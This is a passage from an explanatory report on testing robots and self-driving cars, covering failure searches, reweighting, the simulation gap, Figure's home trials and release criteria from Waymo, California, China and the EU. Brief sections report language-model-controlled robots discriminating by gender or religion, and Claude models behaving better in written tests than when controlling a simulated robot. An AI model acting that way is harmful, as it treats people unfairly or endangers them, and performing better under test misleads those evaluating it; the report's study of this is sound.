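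Searches can also produce failures that would never happen. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing driving software, discards collisions in which the adversary drives unrealistically close or makes a physically implausible manoeuvre. With the same testing budget, it found 60% to 70% more valid failures than a simpler adversary. For the prepared tests in Michigan, the researchers compared the braking each case required with how hard human drivers brake and left out cases that no driver in their data could have handled.

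These filters seem worthwhile, since a list full of impossible crashes wastes engineers' time. But each filter depends on somebody's idea of what is realistic. Uber's software assumed that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, and a filter built on that assumption would have discarded the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg.

If a robot has several failure modes, a search may find one and miss the others. Once adaptive stress testing has found a failure, it searches only for a likelier way to cause that failure. With importance sampling, the problem can be harder to notice. Suppose the hospital robot also hits people once in a million trips because of glare from a window. If the engineers target only wet floors, they will probably report half the true risk, with a misleadingly small margin of error. According to *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*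 (2025), having several failure modes is common in practice, in fields from structural engineering to aerospace.

Mixing targeted and ordinary runs, as Dietrich and colleagues did, offers some protection. Their statistical model missed some of the drone's failures, but the ordinary runs included enough of them to keep the estimate sound. The mixture worked because more than 1% of ordinary runs failed. If the missed failures occurred once in a million runs, 10,000 ordinary runs would have only a 1% chance of including one.

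Another response is to search for different kinds of failure. *Dynasto* groups similar failures and found about 20% more groups than a competing method. Engineers can also repair a failure or exclude it from the search, then search again, though they still won't know how many kinds of failure remain.

Finally, the assumed probabilities may be wrong. If the hospital's floors are wet on one trip in 20 instead of one in 100, the real risk is five times the estimate, and more simulation under the same assumption won't reveal the error. With importance sampling, engineers can easily correct such an error by recalculating the weights with the new figure and reusing all 10,000 trips. They can also try a range of figures and report how much the estimate changes.

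Assumptions about people are harder to check than assumptions about wet floors. In the simulated town, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. But *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains that the researchers adjust the probabilities of human errors until the simulated crash types match real ones, so some of the agreement is built in. The adjustment assumes that crashes increase in proportion to errors, which holds only for small changes, so the researchers make it in several rounds. Even a perfect match wouldn't show how human drivers react to a self-driving car that stops for no apparent reason, because the crash records of human drivers don't contain that information.

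### Retesting on physical robots

Many of these doubts could be addressed by repeating simulated failures with a real robot, using dummies or virtual traffic so that nobody gets hurt. Researchers have done this only in part. In the 2023 track tests, a real car drove among virtual adversaries and some tests ended in virtual crashes, so the method can find failures when the car's steering, brakes and tyres are real. However, those tests were new runs, not repeats of particular simulated crashes.

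Liu and colleagues also ran track tests, which they describe as a demonstration of feasibility. A Tesla passed their tests of two driving skills, but the simulated failures were Autoware's, so this result is little evidence of whether they were real. They also drove an Autoware car on the track and concluded that it should do more to avoid risky situations before they develop. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform on which a real car can face virtual or physical opponents, which become more aggressive if the car copes well. That is a good way to find the car's limits, although it doesn't by itself show how often the car would reach them in traffic. Pasch and colleagues have not yet compared their simulated results with those of a real robot, but they plan to.

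Repeating simulated failures on the track would show how many are false alarms. If 25 of 30 simulated collisions happened again there, engineers could reasonably trust most of the others enough to start repairs. To find failures that the simulator misses, they would also need to repeat simulated successes. If the real robot failed in one of every 200 runs that had gone well in simulation, 30 repeats would have an 86% chance of showing no failures.

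## When trial conditions differ from real use

Replacing a simulator with a physical robot removes only one of the differences between a trial and real use. The test room may still be tidier than customers' rooms, and the person near the robot may be an engineer rather than a child. Differences like these can make a measured failure rate misleading even if the engineers counted every failure correctly.

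### The mix of situations

A robot's failure rate in use depends on which situations it meets and how often it fails in each:

failure rate in use = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here w is a situation's share of use, f is the robot's failure rate in that situation, and the shares add up to 1.

Suppose a company's delivery robot fails at 0.1% of ordinary kerbs and 10% of hard ones, where broken paving or a parked bicycle leaves it little room. The company tests it in a suburb where 1% of kerbs are hard, then launches it in an old city centre where 10% are.

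| | Suburb | City centre |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at ordinary kerbs | 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.099% | 0.90 × 0.1% = 0.090% |
| Failures at hard kerbs | 0.01 × 10% = 0.100% | 0.10 × 10% = 1.000% |
| Overall failure rate | 0.199% | 1.090% |

The robot fails about 5.5 times as often in the city, although the robot itself hasn't changed. If hard kerbs cause all the serious accidents, the risk rises even more, because those accidents become ten times as common.

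If the engineers recorded their results separately for each kind of kerb, they could predict the city's failure rate before the launch by putting the city's share of each kind into the formula. This is called reweighting, and it requires someone to walk around the city counting kerbs, as well as enough trials at hard kerbs. In 10,000 suburban crossings, the robot would meet about 100 hard kerbs and fail at about ten. The true failure rate at hard kerbs could then plausibly be from 6% to 17%, which would put the city's overall rate between about 0.7% and 1.8%. Testing more hard kerbs on purpose would narrow that range.

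Reweighting also assumes that a situation is equally difficult in both places. A "blocked" kerb in the suburb might have one bicycle in front of it, while one in the city has a heap of rental scooters. Engineers can use finer categories, but then they have fewer trials in each.

### Situations that the trials never contained

Reweighting can't help with a situation that never came up in the trials. If the robot has never crossed a kerb in snow, there is no failure rate for that situation to put into the formula.

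The engineers can still calculate how much the unknown failure rate in snow could affect the overall rate. Suppose 2% of the city's crossings will be in snow, and the robot fails on 1.09% of the rest. Its overall failure rate will be 1.07% if it never fails in snow and 3.07% if it always does. More trials in dry weather won't narrow that range. The company has to either test the robot in snow or exclude snow from its operational design domain and keep the robot indoors when it snows.

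That calculation works only for situations somebody has thought of. If nobody at the company realises that rain can make a glass bus shelter hard to detect, the calculation won't include that case.

### Figure's robots at a conveyor belt and in 30 homes

Two tests by the Californian company Figure show how much conditions can vary between trials of similar robots. In May 2026 it livestreamed its humanoids sorting parcels. According to Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026), the demonstration was planned for eight hours but passed 200 hours and about 249,560 parcels, with nobody controlling the robots remotely. The robots had to find each parcel's barcode and place the parcel barcode-down on a conveyor belt, which Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots complete 24-hour nonstop sorting run* calls a narrowly defined workflow. Together they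 handled a parcel about every 2.9 seconds, close to the three seconds that Figure gives for a person.

TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* describes nearly 40 hours with "no reported failures", but that count depends on how failure is defined. Particle.news' *Figure AI Says Helix-02 Humanoids Pass 24-Hour Fully Autonomous Run* mentions an automatic reset for when the control policy gets stuck. The run is therefore better evidence that the robots could keep operating than that nothing went wrong.

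In September 2026 Figure tested a newer system, Helix 2.5, on household chores in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot had learned the chores elsewhere and had no training data from these homes. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) gives the rules, which Figure fixed before the trials began:

| Chore | Required for success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
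| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Folding towels | The four corners of each towel within an inch of meeting | 3 minutes per towel |
| Making a bed | Pillows and both top corners of the duvet in the top third of the bed, with the fabric smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

Figure gave no partial credit, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety. It also set aside the toys, towels and bedding and checked that none had appeared in the training data for the chores. The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. A comparison model without Index, Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, completed about 9%.

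This is good evidence that Index helped, because the two models had the same design and training on the chores, and Figure reports that the evaluation was blind. It doesn't show that Figure's robots became six times better, because the comparison model wasn't the company's previous system, Helix 02. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains that Helix 02 started from a model already trained on images and text, while the comparison model started from random settings. Helix 02 might have scored well above 9% in these homes.

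Comparing the parcel run with the home test doesn't show how much unfamiliar surroundings reduce a robot's performance, because the tasks and the units being counted also differ. Infobae and *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) both point out that Helix 02, which sorted the parcels, depended on data from the places where it would work. But a robot that put away each toy with 96% reliability would tidy a room of 14 toys only 56% of the time, because one missed toy fails the whole attempt. To find out how much unfamiliarity matters, Figure would need to run the same model on the same chores in homes that had supplied its training data.

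Engineers can reasonably train a robot where it will work. If it will only work at one conveyor belt, they should test it at that belt. But the result will mislead a buyer who relies on it for different parcels and a different belt.

The home test resembles real use more closely than most robot trials do, but in a video described by 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), staff scattered the objects and a person handed the robot its basket. The 420 attempts came from only 30 homes, about 14 in each, so they provide less evidence than 420 independent trials would. Figure produced all the results from both tests, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the home results have had no independent peer review. The 56% also does not distinguish a crooked towel from an attempt that a person had to stop for safety.

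### Different people

Gulf News lists children and pets among those a household robot would have to work safely around. People in trials are usually adults who know what the robot is doing, and they may help it without noticing. An engineer steps back when the arm swings round and gives instructions in words that have worked before, whereas a first-time user might stand behind the robot and give a vague instruction such as "put that over there".

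A robot can respond differently to the same request depending on who makes it. Researchers at King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University tested how robots controlled by language models behave when they have personal information such as a person's gender, nationality or religion. According to IMPO's *Popular AI Models Aren’t Ready to Safely Power Robots*, every model tested was prone to discrimination. A company whose testers had similar backgrounds could run thousands of trials without finding this. The formula above can represent these differences if engineers treat "carrying a bag for a young man" and "carrying a bag for an elderly woman" as separate situations, but few teams would do so unless they already suspected a problem.

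### Help that may not be there later

People can also help a robot in ways that don't show up in its success rate. They might reset the scene, choose where the robot starts or write software that does the difficult part. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes tests in which language models controlled robots by writing code. Success rates dropped sharply when the models had to work out how to separate objects in an image or plan a grasp, instead of calling functions people had written for this.

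The help a robot gets in a trial can be as small as one sentence in its instructions. In the RoboColiseum tests of October 2026, which used simulated robots, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that the model lifted the pot steadily with both hands once its instructions told it to hold the handles. A customer is unlikely to think of adding that instruction.

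Help during a trial is a problem only if it is unavailable afterwards or goes unreported. A company can ship the ready-made functions with the robot and keep offering human help, as 1X plans to do with its household robot NEO. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that owners will be able to schedule remote supervision by an expert for unfamiliar or complicated tasks. A success rate that includes the expert's help would be fair for customers who use that service but too high for those who don't want a stranger watching their home through a camera. The article also says that BMW added safety barriers and improved its factory's 5G coverage for a ten-month trial of Figure's robots. Another factory should expect similar results only if it makes similar changes.

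Engineers can find out how much such help contributes by removing it one piece at a time. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) did something similar by giving language models several ways to control the same kinds of robot, from direct motor commands to more general instructions.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge without tethers

DARPA, the US military's research agency, removed several kinds of help at once in its contest for disaster-response robots. At the trials in Florida in December 2013, safety lines could catch a falling robot, and cables could carry its power and communications. Teams attempted eight separate tasks, such as opening a door or climbing a ladder. Operators controlled the robots remotely most of the time, so the robots were less autonomous than most others in this report.

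At the finals in California in June 2015, the robots had no safety lines or cables. They had an hour to attempt a course of eight tasks, using a wireless link that the organisers deliberately degraded. Many robots fell, and this time the falls could damage them or end their runs. Running Man, which came second, fell while waving to the crowd after finishing the course. Three of the 23 teams completed every task, and four scored nothing.

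Several teams later traced falls to their operators' mistakes. The WPI-CMU team reported that its robot got through both days without falling or needing anyone to touch it. The team had written software to detect a likely failure and stop the robot so that an operator could deal with the problem remotely. A robot can therefore work without a tether and still depend heavily on people.

The missing tethers can't be blamed for every fall, because DARPA also changed the tasks, the time limit and the communications, and the teams had 18 months to improve their robots. Even so, the teams that came second and third in the trials did so again in the finals, which the winner of the trials didn't enter. KAIST, which won the finals, had scored only eight of 32 points in 2013, but it returned with a redesigned robot that could kneel and roll on wheels. Trials with protection may therefore give a reasonable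 idea of which robots are better, even when they are little help in predicting how often any of them will fall.

### The simulation gap

The *simulation gap* is the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and in the physical world. The gap was total in RoboBuilder's first round, but correcting the simulator with bench measurements and video closed much of it.

Engineers can also make the simulation more varied instead of more accurate. In *domain randomisation*, they change properties such as friction, weight and lighting from run to run, so that the robot learns to cope with a range that they hope includes the real values. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes training one layer of that system entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments, and then transferring it directly to real robots. Domain randomisation covers only what engineers choose to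 vary. If every simulated floor is hard, the robot gets no practice on thick carpet, however much the friction changes.

The gap may also differ between robots that perform equally well in simulation. In RoboColiseum, degraded camera images lowered the scores of all four language models, but GPT-6.1 Sol lost nearly four times as many points as Claude Opus 5.5. A comparison using only clean images could therefore favour a model that performs poorly when the lens is dirty.

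To measure the gap, engineers can run the same situations both in simulation and on the real robot. They can then use these pairs to correct the result of a much larger set of simulated runs:

estimated real failure rate = failure rate in all simulated runs + (real failures − simulated failures) ÷ number of pairs

Suppose a robot fails in 4% of 10,000 simulated runs. Engineers then choose 100 of the simulated situations at random and repeat them in reality. In four situations the robot fails in both simulation and reality, in five it fails only in reality, and in one it fails only in simulation. It therefore fails nine times in reality and five times in simulation, a difference of four percentage points. Adding this difference to the original 4% gives an estimated real failure rate of 8%.

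Using the simulator this way with 100 pairs of trials gives about as precise an estimate as 140 real trials alone, which saves about 40 real trials. The saving is modest because the simulator missed more than half of the real failures. It would have been much larger if the simulated and real results had agreed more often. If they had agreed no better than chance, the engineers would have done better to ignore the simulator and count the nine real failures.

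*RoboDojo* (2026) should make such pairs easier to collect. It combines a simulated benchmark with real tests that standardise equipment, layout, lighting and scene resets, and researchers can submit their control policies remotely. Standard conditions make it easier to attribute a difference between simulated and real results to the simulator, but the correction applies only under those conditions.

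### Good behaviour in writing

A written test of a robot's judgment differs from real use even more than a simulation does. In the study by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude models behaved better in written tests than when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations.

A written prompt such as "a toddler asks you for a knife" identifies who is asking, but a robot has to recognise the toddler. Suppose a model refuses 99% of the time when it has this information, but recognises the toddler only 80% of the time when it controls a robot. If it hands over the knife whenever it doesn't recognise the toddler, it would fail 1% of written tests and about 21% of robot tests. Training it to refuse more consistently would hardly reduce the second figure, because most of those failures come from not recognising the toddler.

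The formula shows why the researchers warn against treating their results as failure rates for real homes. They measured how often models fail in a few situations built to expose failures, and nobody yet knows how common those situations would be. A household robot might rarely hear a toddler ask for a knife. The robot in the study was also simulated, so the results don't show how the models would behave with a physical one.

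### Convenient tasks and familiar tests

Robot trials are easier to run with tasks that reset themselves, but household tasks seldom do. armnet, an online service, lets anyone test a control policy on a shared pair of robot arms, which must press a green button and then a yellow one. The button box detects whether the robot succeeded, and the buttons spring back for the next attempt, so nobody has to judge the 20 runs or reset the task between them. This makes tests cheap and scoring consistent. But if researchers mostly use tasks like this, they will learn much less about how robots handle tasks that don't reset themselves, such as cleaning up spilled soup.

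Repeating the same test causes a different problem, because engineers gradually fit the robot to it. Suppose a team retrains a robot 20 times and tries each version on the same 50 tasks. If every version has a true success rate of 80%, the best of the 20 will still score about 90% on average, by luck. The team would then release that version and report its score. Testing the chosen version on 50 new tasks would remove this error, provided the team didn't then choose another version.

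Figure sensibly guarded against this in its home test by using one fixed version of its software for each chore and not using the test results to choose it. That protection applies only once, because if Figure studies the failures and returns to the same 30 homes with an improved robot, the homes will no longer be unfamiliar.

NVIDIA says that engineers often draw the training and test scenes for simulated tests from the same visual source, so a high score may show only that the model has memorised the set-up. Fixed sets of tasks also become too easy as models improve. Once every system succeeds more than 90% of the time, the test no longer distinguishes them well, although their failure rates in harder conditions could be very different.

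### Drawing trials from logs of use

The most direct way to get the mix of situations right is to sample from real use. Engineers could pick 500 deliveries at random from a robot's logs and recreate each one in a simulator or on a closed site. Each kind of situation would then come up about as often as it does in real use, without anyone having to estimate how often that is. The Michigan researchers did something similar for roads by basing their simulated traffic on recordings of human drivers.

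Logs can also give a rough idea of what is missing. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates how much of future use will involve kinds of situation that have never yet come up:

share of use in unseen situations ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all situations logged

If engineers sort 5,000 logged crossings into kinds and find 40 kinds that occurred only once, about 0.8% of future crossings should be of a kind not in the log. This estimate depends on how finely they sort the crossings and doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds will be, but it is still better than assuming there won't be any.

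Unfortunately, logs only cover places where the robot already operates. A company about to enter a new city has no logs from there, although it could send people out with cameras. If the robot avoids stairs, its logs will contain few attempts to use them. Recordings also show how people reacted to the robot's behavior at the time, and they may react differently when that behavior changes. If new software makes the robot stop earlier, a pedestrian who once walked around it might step in front of it instead. Random samples also contain few rare situations, so engineers would still need the guided searches from the previous section.

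### Blind and shared testing

Independent evaluators have less reason than a robot's maker to choose favourable conditions or score borderline cases generously. They are also less able to favour a control policy if they don't know which one they are testing. Blind scoring works best when the policies are fairly similar. In a comparison like Figure's, an evaluator who saw one robot finish most beds and another finish almost none could probably guess which policy each was running.

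Centralised tests with fixed tasks can't evaluate general-purpose robot policies across a wide enough range of conditions. *RoboArena* (2025) instead uses a network of evaluators, who choose their own tasks and surroundings but must compare two policies at a time without knowing which is which. In more than 600 comparisons at seven universities, this method ranked seven policies more accurately than centralised testing did. Others can download the evaluation data to check the results.

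That is an improvement, but a ranking doesn't show how often the best policy fails. The tasks evaluators choose may also not match customers' needs. Robotics researchers will probably think of more varied tasks than a single laboratory would, but still do most of them at tables in universities.

Other projects share the robots themselves. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *RoboChallenge* that testing on real machines is indispensable and describe a large-scale service for it. RoboColosseum, a more ambitious project separate from the similarly named RoboColiseum, involves the AI company Hugging Face. O’Shei (2026) reports in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* that the project plans to offer 10,000 hours of testing on more than 100 physical robots in 140 environments and to publish every run, including the failures. The plan dates from November 2026 and has no results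 yet.

At three minutes per attempt, ten thousand hours allows about 200,000 attempts, or 1,400 in each environment. Detecting a ten-point difference between two policies can take about 700 attempts, so the programme could support only about two such comparisons per environment. It would be much better for finding common failures across many environments than for measuring rare ones in any one of them.

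O'Shei expects the published failures to be valuable mainly as training data. They could also help buyers. A hospital, for example, could pick out the runs that resemble its own corridors and reweight the results for its own mix of situations. It could watch the failures and decide which ones would have hurt a patient. If none of the 140 environments had a lift or a bed being wheeled past, the hospital would need to test those situations itself.

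## Deciding that a robot is ready: release criteria and standards

Testing never finds every failure, so some risk remains even after engineers have dealt with every failure mode they know about. Someone has to decide how much of this *residual risk* to accept. Companies and regulators try to make that decision less arbitrary by setting *release criteria*, conditions that a robot must meet before deployment.

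### Technology readiness levels

Research agencies often describe a machine's progress with technology readiness levels, a scale that NASA began developing in the 1970s. It now runs from 1, where researchers have only observed the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has worked in real use. A delivery robot might reach level 4 on a mock pavement in a laboratory, level 6 on a closed site with real kerbs and rain, and level 9 once it has made deliveries for customers.

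Technology readiness levels measure how realistic a robot's demonstrations have been, which helps funding agencies compare projects and engineers plan the next trial. They don't measure how often the robot fails or how much harm it does. Sentry, an underwater survey vehicle, would qualify for level 9, yet something went wrong on 43% of the dives that researchers reviewed. That rate is tolerable for a vehicle with nobody aboard, but it would not be for a robot that lifts patients out of bed.

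A level also applies only to a particular use. A humanoid at level 9 beside a conveyor belt might be at level 6 in an unfamiliar kitchen, so a company that quoted the higher level to households would mislead them.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Robotaxi companies need a more detailed method because they repeatedly release new software to cars already carrying passengers. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo, sets out twelve criteria that the company uses to decide whether a new version can drive without anyone ready to take over. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company also does this review before it enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle.

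| Criterion | Evidence that Waymo considers |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether staff have analysed hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and carried out the resulting safety requirements |
| Cybersecurity | How difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Test results for each requirement, and the risk from any requirement without a pass |
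| Collision avoidance testing | Performance when another road user creates a conflict, compared with a model of a good driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| Rules of the road | Scores in prepared scenarios and rates of compliance on the road |
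| Vulnerable road users | A review of notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Coverage of situations that could cause serious injury, and performance in them |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low" after mitigation, and how quickly staff resolve them |
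| Field safety | Problems found while monitoring cars in service |

Some of these criteria measure how the car drives, while others concern whether people have finished work such as a hazard analysis. The collision avoidance tests compare the car with a model driver who is unimpaired and watching the conflict. That is a harder standard than the average human driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. Waymo predicts collision risk by combining actual collisions and near misses with simulations of how those events could have turned out.

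The high-severity assessment most directly addresses the objection that trials miss rare catastrophic failures. Waymo lists foreseeable situations with a high potential for injury and tracks how often it discovers new ones. A falling discovery rate suggests that the list is nearly complete, just as having few kinds of kerb that appear only once in a delivery robot's log suggests that few kinds remain unseen. But the rate would also fall if the team kept looking in the same places.

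### Who decides, and what a missed target does

The person in charge of each method proposes its targets and reports on how the new software performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result.

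Favarò and colleagues say the board weighs all the criteria together and gives none priority, so missing one target doesn't automatically stop a release. A single event can still block a release or restrict cars already in service, and both have happened. If a risk stays above "very low" after mitigation, staff must escalate it, get it reviewed and approved, and resolve it by a deadline. So Waymo can apparently release software with a known problem if its reviewers accept the risk.

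The board can also approve a release with limits, such as excluding dense fog, updating a few cars first, capping the fleet's mileage or allowing fewer miles in a city where conditions are less certain. Suppose the evidence shows only that a new version will seriously injure someone no more than once in 2 million miles. With a cap of 200,000 miles, the company would expect at most 0.1 serious injuries before it reviewed the evidence again, compared with up to ten over 20 million miles. The cap limits the total harm while the company learns more, but it doesn't reduce the danger to a pedestrian who meets one of the cars.

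### Waymo as its own judge

Waymo wrote this method, sets the targets and decides whether it has met them. A separate team documents the reasoning and another reviewer checks that team's work for bias, but all of them work inside the company. The paper says that Waymo compares its collision rates with those of human drivers, but it gives no numerical targets, so readers can't tell how bad a result would have to be for the board to refuse a release.

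Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators should agree first on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks. That order seems sensible for an industry standard, but it doesn't explain why Waymo couldn't publish the targets it already uses. *Safe to Deploy* claims that no self-driving car company had previously shared this much detail about its safety processes. That may be true, but nobody can use those details to check the results of the processes.

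Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor, argued in 2023 that the industry should not judge autonomous vehicles safe just because they cause less harm on average than human drivers. A fleet could injure fewer people overall but more pedestrians, or drive in a way that a court would find negligent in a human driver.

Favarò and colleagues say that the choice between average harm and behaviour in individual events is a false one, and that Waymo considers both. The separate criteria for road rules and vulnerable road users support that claim. But without the targets, outsiders can't tell how much extra risk to cyclists, if any, the board would accept in return for fewer collisions overall.

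### Safety cases and UL 4600

Waymo's criteria also form the main branches of its *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for the invented hospital robot might begin by claiming that the robot is safe enough to carry linen through the corridors. Narrower claims would support this one, such as that the robot detects people in doorways and can stop in time, each with its own test results. A reviewer can then look for the weakest step instead of having to accept or reject the whole argument.

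A team writing a safety case usually wants approval, so it may look harder for supporting evidence than for mistakes. Partly for this reason, Waymo separates the people who write its safety case from those who run the tests.

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. Koopman led the writing of its first edition, which the standards organisation UL published in 2020. The standard lists what a safety case should cover but does not set an acceptable failure rate or a minimum number of test miles. It also requires *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. The company keeps measuring these after release. If one crosses its threshold, the claim no longer holds and the company has to fix the safety case, the robot or both.

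The hospital robot's indicators might include these:

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator after release | What crossing the threshold means |
|---|---|---|
| The floor is wet on no more than 1% of trips | Share of trips with a wet floor | The team has underestimated the risk of a collision |
| The robot misses no more than one person in 1,000 | People missed, according to staff who review a sample of videos | Detection is worse than it was in trials |
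| Operators answer 99% of calls for help within ten seconds | Share of calls answered late | The robot can't rely on its human backup |

The first indicator would show the team, before the robot hit anyone, that engineers had underestimated how often the floors are wet, which is the error described in the section on guided searches. If the team counted only collisions, it wouldn't learn of the error until one happened.

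These indicators can test only the claims in the safety case. If the safety case doesn't mention glare from windows, the team won't have an indicator for it. An indicator that counts deaths reveals a problem only after people have died, so teams also need indicators for near misses and for the assumptions behind their estimates.

### California's three stages

In California, a company needs state permits as well as its own approval to test or deploy autonomous vehicles. Under rules adopted in April 2026, manufacturers must test with a safety driver, then without a driver, before applying to deploy their vehicles commercially. The California DMV requires 50,000 miles at each testing stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Before the first stage, the DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7* requires tests under controlled conditions that resemble the intended operational design domain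 as closely as practicable.

According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), California is the only state that requires a set number of test miles. The law firm contrasts this requirement with the hundreds of millions of miles it could take to demonstrate safety. A car with a hundred times the human death rate would have about a 90% chance of completing both stages of the required testing, 100,000 miles in total, without killing anyone.

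The mileage requirement is more useful for finding common failures. A fault that causes a failure every 10,000 miles on average has a 99% chance of appearing within 50,000 miles. But California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8* doesn't require a company to drive those miles with one version of its software, so the version it releases may have covered very few of them.

Evidence about rarer failures has to come from the safety case, which California now also requires. The California DMV's definition of a safety case has 14 elements, from cybersecurity to remote assistance. Under the testing element, a company's description "may include" how its tests cover unsafe scenarios that nobody yet knows about, so covering them appears to be optional. Companies also describe their evidence instead of submitting all of it. The DMV explains that the full evidence may be long and highly technical, and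 that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving. When it reviews a safety case, the DMV can consult outside experts and ask the company for more information.

Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) says that before granting a deployment permit, the department must find that the company's testing shows no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define. The company must also certify that it is satisfied, based on its own tests, that its vehicles are safe. The state therefore adds a second safety decision to a process like Waymo's, but neither the department nor the company has to use a published number.

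Draft wording in California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.7* (2026) would have required safety performance indicators, but the department left them out of the final definition. It still collects reports of crashes, stranded cars, hard braking and system failures. The system failure reports replaced disengagement reports. All of these reports can reveal a dangerous car, but nobody has to connect them to a particular claim in the safety case.

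Besides granting or revoking a permit, the department can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions, much as Waymo's board can. A company that wants to change certain operating conditions has to update its safety case and, for most light vehicles, drive another 25,000 test miles. According to Covington, these changes range from the level of automation to the days of operation.

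Companies objected that California's safety-case requirement goes further than the definition in UL 4600, but the department kept it. Federal law could still override the state. In May 2026 Sidley reported that the SELF-DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would bar states from restricting automated driving systems whose makers have developed a safety case. If the bill passed, a state would have less power to refuse a car whose safety case it found unconvincing, so the quality of safety cases would matter even more.

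### China's humanoid standards

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027, rely much more on numbers. Five set technical requirements, and the sixth describes a simulation platform on which different companies can run the same tests. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) gives some of the thresholds in an interview with E Lei, head of standards at the Beijing humanoid robot centre that led drafting of the motion-control part.

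| Ability or behaviour | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% success |
| Grasping fragile or easily deformed objects | At least 85% success |
| Extracting and combining information | At least 95% accuracy |
| Walking on flat ground without a load | Top stable speed of at least 1 metre per second |
| Moving heavy objects | At least 15 kg, as a recommendation |
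| Sensing its own joints and posture | At least 200 updates per second |
| Moving near people | No more than 0.5 metres per second |

E calls these numbers a minimum. He says the drafters settled on them after repeated discussions with leading companies, start-ups and customers. The numbers are therefore probably realistic, but the companies helped to set tests they will have to pass. E's centre also develops robots and is already measuring its own work against the standards.

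The standards should make advertising claims easier to check. E gives the example of parcel sorting, where companies define their hourly rates differently, so buyers can't compare the rates. With common tests, a buyer can at least compare how well two robots grasp the same kind of object.

Only the last threshold in the table, the speed limit, directly limits harm. Beijing Daily calls it both a recommended maximum and a red line, so it is unclear whether a faster robot would fail. A speed limit also does little to limit the harm from falls. A 60 kg humanoid walking at 0.5 metres per second has about 7.5 joules of kinetic energy. If it topples and its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, it releases about 470 joules, roughly 60 times as much.

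### The missing safety standard for balancing robots

Falls are one reason humanoids need their own safety standard. Engineers can make most industrial robots safe in an emergency by cutting the power, but a humanoid that loses power falls over. ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, including two-legged ones. *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), Le Fil Robotique's summary of a guide written for the French trade publication Robot Magazine, reports that the standard was unpublished and had no announced date as of September 2026. The new edition of ISO 13482, which covers service robots, was in the final stage of approval.

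Standard tests of what walking robots can do arrived sooner. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) reports that an international standard now sets out tests for humanoids and robot dogs on stairs, slopes and obstacles. A robot could do well in all of these tests and still be dangerous to people nearby when it falls.

This order of events causes a practical problem in Europe, where the EU Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess their machines' risks and meet the regulation's safety requirements. Normally they can follow a harmonised standard, one recognised by the EU, and authorities then presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. No such standard yet fully covers a walking humanoid, so its manufacturer will have to do more itself to show that the robot meets the requirements.

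The regulation also requires an outside body to assess some machines, including those that use self-evolving machine learning for safety functions. Waymo's internal review lacks this outside check, but the outside body also has to decide what evidence is enough when there is no standard to follow.

Le Fil Robotique adds that which standards apply to a robot depends on its use, not its appearance. The same humanoid may fall under one set of standards on a production line and another when it serves the public. A factory buying one therefore needs to decide where the robot will work, what it will do and who will be nearby before asking whether it complies.

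### What each requirement covers

Some of the requirements measure whether the robot can do its work, some limit the harm when it fails, and the others require evidence about failures too rare to appear in ordinary trials.

| Source of the requirement | Capability | Limits on harm | Evidence on rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|
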